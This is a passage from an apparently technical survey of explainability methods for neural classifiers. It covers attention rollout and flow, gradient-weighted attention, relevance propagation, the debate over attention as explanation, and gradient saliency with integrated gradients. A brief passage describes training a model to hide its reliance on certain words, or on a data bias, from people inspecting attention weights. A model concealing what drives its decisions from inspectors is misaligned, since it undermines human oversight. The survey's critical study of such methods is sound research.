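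These shares are based on slopes, so they measure sensitivity to small changes rather than the amount of information a position contains. A simple linear map could still identify the original token from the last layer's representation 93 per cent of the time. Although a position keeps a recognisable trace of its token, an attention weight of 0.9 on that position does not mean that the word itself receives a weight of 0.9.

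Information can also bypass attention. Each attention layer has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, and the attention weights don't show how much of the result came through that connection.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, address both problems by tracing the weights back to the input. They average the heads of each layer l into one matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ and use the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

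A⁽ˡ⁾ = 0.5·W⁽ˡ⁾ + 0.5·I.

Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

Rollout = A⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · A⁽²⁾ · A⁽¹⁾.

Each entry in the product of the layers' attention matrices is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input token to a position in the final layer, where a path's weight is the product of the attention weights along it.

A simple example has two positions and two layers. In the first layer, position 1 puts weight 0.1 on itself and 0.9 on position 2, while position 2 puts 0.5 on each. In the second layer, position 1 puts 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on position 2. A heatmap of position 1's weights in the second layer would give the first token 0.9. Multiplying the raw weights across both layers gives it only 0.14, because after the first layer position 1 consists mostly of the second token. Rollout, which includes the residual connections, gives it 0.535.

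The result of attention rollout depends heavily on how it treats the residual connection. Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, an assumption that comes from treating a layer as x + Wx, without its value matrices. Even if attention adds only a tiny vector to a long one, rollout still assigns half of the result to attention.

Attention flow, the second method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow that can reach each token. The capacity of a path is its smallest weight rather than the product of its weights. In the example, the method gives 0.60 and 0.50, which add up to more than 1 because it computes each token's flow separately. It is much slower than rollout on long inputs.

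In a small model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, both methods had a correlation of about 0.7 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights. On a sentiment classifier, neither method correlated with gradients above 0.14.

Attention rollout uses an identity matrix to represent residual connections, although *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) states that it ignores them. It leaves out the value vectors, the processing between attention layers, and the class score. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a description of "attention-mediated propagation", not of the exact evolution of the network's hidden states.

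### Signs, heads and classes

Neither raw weights nor rollout involve the class score, so both are the same for every class. If a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, one heatmap has to explain both scores. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, make the map class-specific by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to that weight:

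Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺.

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. The method starts with R = I and updates it at each layer by

R ← R + Ā·R.

The unchanged R on the right represents the residual connection. The classification token's row in the final R contains the scores.

In the two-token example, the gradients are 0.1 and 3.0, and multiplying them by the attention weights gives 0.09 and 0.30, which are exactly the tokens' contributions. The gradient reflects the size and sign of the value's effect, as well as the computation between the attention layer and the class score. It also helps when combining heads, because a head that barely affects the class score has small gradients. Raw attention weights don't show how much each head affects the score, and Lopardo and colleagues note that averaging the heads and taking their maximum can produce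 very different explanations.

The method still does not capture the competition between weights that makes the first token's leave-one-out score −2.61, because the gradient is computed as if each weight could change without the others. It also discards negative products. The table compares the scores when the second token's value adds 3.0 per unit of weight and when it subtracts 3.0.

| Score | First token (second adds) | Second token (adds) | First token (second subtracts) | Second token (subtracts) |
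|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value norm | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Attention × gradient, negatives removed | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | −2.61 | 0.29 | 2.79 | −0.31 |

In the last column, removing negatives makes the second token look irrelevant, although it is the only reason the class score is below zero. The method can also make a token with no net effect look relevant, because it removes negatives before averaging the heads. If a token adds 0.3 through one head and subtracts 0.3 through another, the two effects cancel, but the token still gets a score of 0.15.

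Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a test for the sign, or polarity, of a score. They take the feature x* with the largest score in absolute terms, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*).

Removing a token with a positive score should lower the model's confidence, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. If the score and ΔC have opposite signs, the explanation fails for that input. Raw attention fails in the first case in the table, because its top token has a positive weight and removing that token raises the class score.

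Raw attention failed on 31 per cent of Yelp reviews, 28 per cent of news articles and 40 per cent of questions about images. Multiplying attention by its gradient, and keeping negative values, reduced these rates to 2, 3 and 6 per cent. Value norms did about as badly as raw attention overall, which is to be expected because they are never negative.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a method must be able to identify the sign, but their results suggest that the size of the gradient matters just as much. When they kept only the gradient's sign, the top token stayed the same as for raw attention, and the failure rate on Yelp fell from 31 to 16 per cent. When they kept only its size, every score remained positive but the top token could change, and the rate fell to 15 per cent. Almost every method failed more often in deeper networks. The test checks only the top feature, so a method can pass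 it while ranking all the others wrongly.

Some newer methods keep the negative products. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) describes BiCAM, which combines attention weights, value vectors and the class gradient for image patches and sums the results over the last two-thirds of the layers. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, it marks the elephant as supporting the class "tusker" and the zebra as counting against it, and these roles reverse for the class "zebra".

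But BiCAM uses a softened version of the network's attention weights. It halves the query-key scores before the softmax, and in the two-token example this would change the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The maps matched object outlines best with this setting. But when Su and Luo removed patches in order of their scores, their measure of faithfulness was higher with even softer weights, and also when they included all the layers. The chosen settings therefore favour plausibility over faithfulness.

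*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that gives more weight to attention heads with larger gradients. It adds the layers' maps together because multiplying many matrices can make the scores fade. Like BiCAM, it skips the early layers, which its designers consider noisy. But skipping them brings back the mixing problem, because a position in a later layer represents a blend of patches while the heatmap colours only one. FocusViT had the highest faithfulness correlation of six methods on all five image datasets, but the values were low, from 0.03 to 0.16.

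### Different weights with the same output

Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 produce an output of 1. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also produce 1, although the middle token now has the lowest weight instead of the highest.

Brunner and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever a text is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors uⱼ of the n tokens. Its rank is at most the dimension of a value vector, dᵥ. If n is larger than dᵥ, there are changes Ã to the weights, other than zero, for which

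ÃT = 0, and therefore (A + Ã)T = AT.

The new weights must still add up to 1, which removes one more degree of freedom, so the result holds whenever n is greater than dᵥ + 1. They must also stay positive, which a small enough change always allows because softmax weights are never exactly zero. In BERT dᵥ is 64, so for every text of 66 tokens or more, infinitely many sets of weights would give a head the same output.

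As a repair, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect:

A⊥ = A − (projection of A onto the null space of T),

where the null space contains all the changes that T turns into zero. In the three-token example, both sets of weights become 0, 0.2 and 0.4. For BERT, effective attention removed the peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths.

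The corrected weights need not add up to 1, and some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) therefore uses a different projection, which leaves the output unchanged and keeps the sum of the weights at 1. In the example, this gives each token a weight of one-third. The two corrections rank the tokens differently even though they start from the same output and values.

The theorem implies that not every difference in colour on a heatmap reflects a difference in importance, since some of those differences don't affect the result. Multiplying the weights by the values doesn't solve this problem. In the example, the contributions are 0, 0.6 and 0.4 with the first set of weights, and 0, 0.2 and 0.8 with the second. The theorem doesn't imply that the network might have used other weights, because the network computes exactly one set for each input. It also doesn't show that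 the network's queries and keys could have produced the alternatives, a condition that *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds to the definition.

### Relevance propagation with fixed weights

Relevance propagation starts from the class score and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs in proportion to what they added:

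Rⱼ = Σᵢ [xⱼ·wⱼᵢ / Σₘ xₘ·wₘᵢ]·Rᵢ,

where wⱼᵢ is the parameter that connects input j to output i. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Unlike rollout, the method includes the value vectors and the processing between attention layers.

Transformers complicate this scheme in two ways. First, large numbers can cancel at a residual connection. If the two branches carry 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into relevances of 1,000 and −999. Second, attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, rescale the relevances to keep them bounded. They then multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, set negative values to zero, average the heads, add the identity matrix and multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.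 Their simpler 2021 method uses the attention weights in place of the relevances.

A later method, AttnLRP, gives half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax by the rule

R(sⱼ) = sⱼ·[R(αⱼ) − αⱼ·Σₘ R(αₘ)].

In the two-token example, this assigns a relevance of −0.29 to the first query-key score and 0 to the second. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights and output unchanged but changes the relevances to −0.42 and 0.13.

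*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem with products. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 by multiplying 2 and 3 first, equal splitting gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases.

Unlike AttnLRP, CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. In the two-token example, it gives the plain contributions, 0.09 and 0.30. On short film-review sentences classified by BERT, CP-LRP scores had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out scores, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.08 for rollout. In tests that switched methods one layer or a few layers at a time, treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's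 rule for splitting relevance could be the better choice.

Ignoring how the weights respond to the input improves the match with an experiment in which they do respond, and You and colleagues point to errors in the softmax rule as an explanation. The rule uses the slope at the current scores, whereas removing a token reduces its weight to zero. Softmax also gives every token a positive weight even when all the query-key scores are equal, and the method can spread relevance over tokens that have no effect.

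Fixed weights don't always do better. On full-length film reviews, the correlation was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP, perhaps because longer texts contain more features that carry overlapping information. On the short sentences, AttnLRP did slightly better in a test that removed words in order of their scores. Fixed weights also can't reproduce the effect of removing a token that holds most of the attention. The first token in the example is one such token, and CP-LRP scores it at 0.09 while leave-one-out scores it at −2.61.

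## Experiments on attention in text classifiers

Most experiments in the dispute over attention date from 2019 and 2020, and most used recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They found that neither held consistently.

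Their main classifier was a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) with a single attention layer. A BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary, so its representation of each word can depend on every other word.

Jain and Wallace trained such networks on 12 datasets. Seven were for two-way classification, such as positive or negative film reviews, world or business news, and hospital discharge summaries with or without diabetes. Four were for answering questions about a passage. The last was for natural language inference, in which the network decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

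### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. For the BiLSTM, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts about baseball to 0.47 on discharge summaries without diabetes. The mean τ between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. They also trained a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer averages them. For this network, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Replacing the BiLSTM with this network raised τ on film reviews from 0.37 to about 0.65.

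The formula for the gradient explains much of this difference. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so the slope of the class score f with respect to the word xₜ is

∂f/∂xₜ = Σⱼ αⱼ·∂cⱼ/∂xₜ,

where αⱼ is the attention weight on position j and cⱼ is what that position adds to the score per unit of weight. In the simpler network, cⱼ depends only on the word at position j. The sum then shrinks to αₜ·∂cₜ/∂xₜ, and the attention weight directly multiplies the slope, so some agreement is built in. In a BiLSTM, every cⱼ can depend on every word. The slope for "waste" includes a term for the position of "time", another for "movie", and so on, each multiplied by the attention weight on that position. A word can therefore have a steep slope even if the weight on its own position is close to zero.

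Leave-one-out scores also correlated more strongly with attention for the simpler encoder, with an average τ about 0.375 higher. Leave-one-out reruns the whole network with a word removed, so holding the attention weights fixed can't explain this gap.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, but most words in a long review hardly matter, and their ranking is mostly noise. This noise could lower τ even if attention identified the few important words correctly. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The same noise should have lowered that correlation too. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures on the top few words.

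A low correlation counts against attention only if the other measure is reliable. According to Chaszczewicz, Neely and colleagues (2021) argue that testing for agreement assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal, and they found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients that much could use them instead.

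The comparison with gradients is therefore weak evidence on its own. The comparison with leave-one-out is stronger, because those scores come from actually removing words. A τ of 0.3 means that the attention ranking is a poor guide to the effects of removing single words, though attention could still pick out words that matter only together. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed much of Jain and Wallace's argument but found these correlation experiments convincing.

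### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In the second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. They kept a trained network's representation of each word and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text. For many texts the prediction barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. In the review containing "what a waste of time", the median change in the score was 0.006.

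They then searched for adversarial weights, chosen to differ as much as possible from the originals without changing the predicted probabilities by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the divergence was close to the maximum. In the film review, the adversarial weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the score was still 0.01. The main exception was discharge summaries that the network classified as diabetic. A few words in these summaries revealed the diagnosis, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

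Tutek and Šnajder explain why these networks tolerate such changes. The final layer, which follows the attention layer, is linear, so the class score is a weighted average of the scores that each position would produce alone:

f = Σⱼ αⱼ·cⱼ.

If three positions would each produce scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 on their own, any set of attention weights gives a result between 2.9 and 3.1. Trained BiLSTMs are often close to this, because the encoder spreads the evidence from a few telling words over the whole text. On news articles that the network classified correctly, a single position on its own gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89.

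Tutek and Šnajder then changed the training to keep each position's representation close to its own word. One version penalised the distance between the two. On the news articles, this lowered the single-position probability to 0.62. Shuffling the weights now reduced F1 (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, here out of 100) by 14.6 points, compared with 3.9 before. Performance without shuffling fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. They see this greater sensitivity to shuffling as favouring attention, since fewer alternative heatmaps now fit the same prediction. But a prediction can depend on the weights even if the weights rank the words incorrectly, and Tutek and Šnajder don't claim that their remedy is sufficient.

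Wiegreffe and Pinter object that swapping attention weights in a frozen network proves little. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, and no trained network had produced the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had also searched for adversarial weights separately for each text. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number.

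The formula above supports this objection. Since f is an average of the cⱼ, at least one position scores at or above f and at least one scores at or below it. Putting all the weight on two such positions, in the right proportion, reproduces f exactly. A long review usually offers many such pairs, including pairs of words that originally had almost no weight. Adversarial weights can therefore exist even in a network whose predictions depend heavily on attention, so their existence doesn't show that the actual weights were unimportant. The diabetes exception is consistent with this, because few positions other than the words that indicate diabetes would score as high as f.

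Shuffling the attention weights is more informative. If the positions' scores differed widely, random shuffles would often change the prediction substantially. When shuffling barely changes the prediction, the weights made little difference to it, and a heatmap of the weights can't explain it. The word "waste" may still have determined the review's classification if the encoder carried its influence to the other positions.

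Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training the same BiLSTM with equal weights on every word. F1 (now on a scale from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts. They dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The loss was larger on film reviews (0.902 to 0.879) and diabetes (0.775 to 0.706). The test gives researchers a reason to exclude some datasets from the dispute, but it doesn't help anyone who has already used attention heatmaps to explain a news classifier.

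### Adversaries trained as whole networks

To replace the search for individual sets of weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to match the first network's predictions while attending to different words. For each text it minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where a is the adversary and b the original network. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the difference between their predictions, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the difference between their attention weights. The setting λ determines how strongly the training rewards different attention. The adversary must produce all its weights with one set of parameters, so it has much less freedom than a separate search for each text.

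Such adversaries exist. On film reviews, one had an F1 of 0.905 although its attention weights differed from the original's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum. On short film-review sentences, the weights could change almost arbitrarily without making the predictions worse. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but say the separate searches considerably exaggerated how easy it is. They also trained eight ordinary networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied little on the short sentences but a great deal on discharge summaries for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those summaries less remarkable.

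They then tested whether the adversaries' weights were as useful as the originals. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately and imposed a fixed set of weights on it. The table shows its F1 with each set.

| Weights imposed on the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
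| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights were better than the ones the simple classifier learned for itself, so ordinary training does direct attention towards informative words. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. (Anaemia is an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to its skewed data.)

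This diagnostic shows that the weights mark words that are useful to a different classifier, not that the BiLSTM relied on those words. The adversary is a counterexample to the idea that attention weights show which words a model relies on. It classified film reviews as well as the original did, yet the words it attended to were poor evidence by themselves, so its encoder must have moved evidence from other words into those positions. A heatmap of its weights would mislead anyone who used it to identify the words that decided the classification.

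Bastings and Filippova describe a training method by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that lowers the attention on a chosen set of words, even though the network demonstrably still relies on them. Tutek and Šnajder infer that a developer could train a model to use a bias in the data and hide this from anyone who inspects the attention weights.

Two later attempts to repeat the adversarial training show its limits. Tutek and Šnajder found the results hard to interpret. An adversary that must copy the original model's mistakes will probably use similar patterns in the data, which limits how much its attention can differ. A large difference also doesn't show whether the new weights are misleading or just another reasonable choice. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method didn't produce different attention weights for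 question answering or natural language inference.

A disagreement about what an explanation has to do underlies these experiments. Wiegreffe and Pinter say attention provides "an" explanation, not "the" explanation, so a second one doesn't make the first false. Jain and Wallace allow that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but would want the model to highlight all of them. If the purpose is a plausible rationale, Wiegreffe and Pinter's position is reasonable, and they say testing it requires human judges. If the purpose is to find out which words the network relied on, they agree that it matters whether very different weights could lead to the same prediction. They also say their results should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation in attention weights.

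### How many weights must go before the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero instead of rearranging them, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings. Their test is less demanding than Jain and Wallace's because it ignores the encoder and measures only whether a weight shows the importance of the representation it multiplies.

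Removing the position with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random position. But many of the differences were close to zero, even when the largest weight exceeded the random position's weight by 0.4. In 84 to 90 per cent of documents, neither removal changed the decision. These networks attended to sentences, often ten or fewer per document, so Serrano and Smith found it surprising that removing the top sentence so rarely changed the decision. They suggest that several sentences in a document often support the same answer.

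They then removed positions in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a random order, with the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and with that gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than the random order. But in all 16 combinations of dataset and network with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as those in which attention needed fewer.

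Attention weights can do worse than gradients in a test that removes positions in ranked order until the decision flips. In a small example, three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and alone they would produce scores of −1, 4 and 1. The class score is the weighted average, 0.9, and the decision flips if it falls below zero. Removing the first position, which has the largest weight, raises the score to 2.8, because that position was evidence against the decision. Removing the second as well leaves a score of 1, so the decision still hasn't flipped. The gradient order starts with the second position, and removing it alone lowers the score to −0.43. The test heavily penalises attention weights for having no sign, and it suits gradients because they measure how each weight affects the decision being tested.

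The encoder mattered here too. Recurrent networks that attended directly to words often kept their decision until most positions were removed. Networks whose encoder combined each word only with its two neighbours on either side changed their decision much sooner, and networks without an encoder sooner still. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, although multiplying the two was often more efficient. Both this study and Jain and Wallace's found attention most informative when each position still represented its own word.

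### Tasks with two texts

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that the earlier experiments used the wrong kind of task. When a classifier takes a single text as input, it compares every word with the same learned vector. They argue that the resulting weights act as gates, which scale each word's representation up or down, and don't reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. When the network takes two texts, such as a question and a passage, the weights on one depend on the other.

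In these experiments, changing the attention weights lowered accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. On single-text tasks, training with equal weights lowered accuracy by an average of about 0.5 points, and shuffling the weights after training lowered it by 4.2. On a standard dataset for natural language inference, training with equal weights lowered accuracy from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent. On the three simplest question-answering tasks, shuffling lowered accuracy by more than 65 points.

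But the design of the network explains much of that collapse. In the main model for pairs of texts, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first text's words, and the second text affects the result only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes the second text's influence. Natural language inference has three possible answers, so an accuracy of 33.9 per cent is about what guessing would achieve. The experiment shows that the network depends on its attention weights, but it doesn't test whether they rank the first text's words by importance. For single texts, calling the weights a gate doesn't settle whether they indicate importance either, since a gate that shuts out the word "waste" could change a prediction.

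Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the annotators said yes for 84 per cent of film reviews and 98.5 per cent of question-answering examples. With shuffled weights, they said yes for only 12 per cent of the reviews, yet the network still classified 84 per cent of all the reviews correctly. Its accuracy on the question-answering examples was only 24 per cent. On the film reviews, then, the original weights looked plausible to people, but the network's accuracy hardly depended on them.

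### Attention and methods built for input attribution

Bastings and Filippova question efforts to repair attention, since other methods already aim to score the input words. Most papers in the dispute are meant to show a model's developer which words were most relevant to a prediction, and they find no compelling reason to prefer attention for that purpose. Gradient methods, relevance propagation and leave-one-out typically cover the whole computation from the input words to the class score. An attention weight describes only one step in the middle, after the encoder may have mixed information from different words.

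Convenience is a weak reason to use attention instead of saliency methods, since computing a gradient takes only one more line of code. Machine translation researchers first used attention to show which source word matches which translated word, but Ding and colleagues found in 2019 that saliency methods matched the words better.

They show that attention is unsuitable for identifying which words mattered to a prediction, but not that any alternative is accurate. They endorse no specific method and warn that some saliency methods give unreliable results. They also point out that a list of scores per word can hardly explain a deep nonlinear network fully. They defend research into what attention does inside a network, which they treat as a separate question.

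Despite its title, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) didn't test attention weights. Its "attention" explanations were heatmaps from five attribution methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad, for a network that classified bird photographs and has no attention layer. Akula and Zhu assigned 180 people without a background in computer vision to nine groups. Eight groups saw one kind of explanation each, and the ninth saw only the network's predictions. The participants then had to predict which images the network would classify correctly.

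People who saw heatmaps did not do significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Explanations that described the influence of concepts such as stripes did help, as did explanations that showed what would have to change in the image for the network to choose a different class. Participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. Akula and Zhu relied on earlier work for the claim that the heatmaps were faithful and did not check it themselves. The study is evidence that heatmaps may not help people predict a classifier's mistakes, but it does not show whether attention weights in a text classifier are faithful.

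### Transformers and interventions on attention heads

The results for BiLSTMs may not hold for transformers. Serrano and Smith did not test multi-head attention and warned that it might behave differently. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in BERT and found that accuracy fell substantially, even when the task involved only one text. In a transformer, attention is the only step that moves information between words, so shuffling the weights disrupts the whole computation. The drop in accuracy shows that BERT depends on its attention weights, but not that the weight on a word measures that word's importance.

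More recent tests rank the tokens and remove them in order. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which proposes an attribution method based on the network's internal activations, also tests raw attention and rollout. In one set of results for a transformer classifier, removing the tokens with the most attention first lowered the class score by an average of 0.164 on Yelp reviews, while removing those with the least attention first lowered it by 0.177. On short film-review sentences, the figures were 0.260 and 0.323. The attention ranking therefore did slightly worse than its reverse on these two datasets. It did better than its reverse on longer film reviews (0.272 against 0.157) and marginally better on Amazon reviews. Rollout did worse than its reverse on three of the four datasets.

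The new method scored between 0.68 and 0.74 when its top-ranked tokens were removed first. Its designers ran the comparison themselves, and removing tokens creates unusual inputs that can distort the scores. Comparing an attention ranking with its reverse is less open to these objections because both rankings use the same removal procedure and neither is the designers' own method.

By 2026 the textbook summary of the dispute was that attention weights are not unique. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives as the main criticism that different weights can produce the same prediction, and names rollout and relevance propagation as the standard replacements. This is one of the weaker arguments, for the reasons given above. Two stronger objections are that the encoder mixes information from different words and that attention weights don't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction.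 Rollout corrects only part of the mixing problem.

Other researchers have studied whole attention heads rather than attention weights. In an ablation experiment, they set a head's output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and measure how much worse the model performs. Kadem and Zheng review this work in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Models can usually lose many of their heads with little harm, but a few heads are critical. Heads with readable attention patterns are sometimes dispensable, and some critical heads have patterns that are hard to interpret. The review is less reliable on the earlier dispute. For example, it credits Serrano and Smith with measurements on BERT's heads that they never made.

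Researchers can also change what a model does by strengthening or weakening its attention heads. Kadem and Zheng describe experiments by Basile and colleagues (2025), who found heads associated with particular subjects and rescaled their output. Suppressing heads linked to toxic language made the model produce less of it, and removing heads linked to countries hurt its answers to geography questions more than its other answers. These experiments are much better evidence that a component matters than a heatmap is, because the experimenters changed the component and observed the result.

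However, removing an attention head removes its values as well as its weights, so a large effect doesn't validate the head's heatmap. Ablation also usually measures a head's importance over a whole dataset, while a heatmap is supposed to explain one prediction. Like leave-one-out, ablation can understate importance. Kadem and Zheng report that some backup heads become active only when another head is missing, so a head can look unimportant even though the intact model relies on it. Setting a head to zero may also exaggerate its importance, because it can give later layers inputs unlike those in training and so cause errors.

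## How gradient saliency maps are computed and where they go wrong

Unlike an attention weight, a gradient describes the whole computation from the input features to the class score, and two networks that compute the same function always have the same gradient. Problems arise when people treat the gradient as a measure of how much the network relied on each feature. Several later methods were developed to fix one of these problems, but most of them introduced another.

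### The plain gradient and saturation

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is w·x + b. The size of each weight in w shows how strongly the score depends on that pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score S:

wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ.

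A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so they scored each pixel by the largest of its three derivatives, ignoring signs. They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of the image.

A gradient saliency map shows the slope of the score with respect to each feature, not how much the feature contributes to the score. The two differ most where the score has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Suppose a classifier computes f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) from a single feature, and x = 1. The score is 0.993 higher than at x = 0, but the slope has fallen from 5 to 5·exp(−5), or about 0.034. The feature accounts for the entire score, yet it would look almost irrelevant on the map.

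In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, the usual nonlinear step in image classifiers. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

Probabilities saturate as well. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two logits, and at p = 0.99 that factor is 0.0099. This shrinks every pixel's score by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Saturation inside the network is worse because it can hide some features but not others.

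### Gradient × input and integrated gradients

A simple way to turn slopes into estimated contributions is to multiply each slope by the feature's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ·∂S/∂xᵢ.

Gradient × input doesn't fix saturation, and it still gives 0.034 in the example above. An edge in the photograph can also produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none, as *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out. And a pixel whose value is zero always gets a score of zero. If zero stands for black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises it correctly.

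Integrated gradients, introduced earlier, deals with saturation because it uses the average slope between a baseline x̄ and the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)·∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

For f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) and a baseline of zero, the integral is 0.993, the full rise in the score. A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. In this example, 20 points give only 0.874 and 300 give 0.985. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check that the contributions add up to the difference in score, and to use more points if they don't.

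That check can't detect a bad baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has a score near zero and contains no signal, and for object recognition they suggest a black image. Suppose a classifier finds dark balls on light backgrounds by computing

f = background brightness − ball brightness,

with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In one photograph the ball has a brightness of 0.1 and the background 1, so the score is 0.9. Every uniform image, whether black, grey or white, has a score of zero.

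| Baseline | Contribution of the ball | Contribution of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| White | 0.9 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 0.9. With the black baseline, the map attributes the whole score to the background and marks the ball as slight evidence against a ball. The arithmetic is correct, since the ball barely differs from the baseline and that small difference lowers the score. But the map would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network used the ball.

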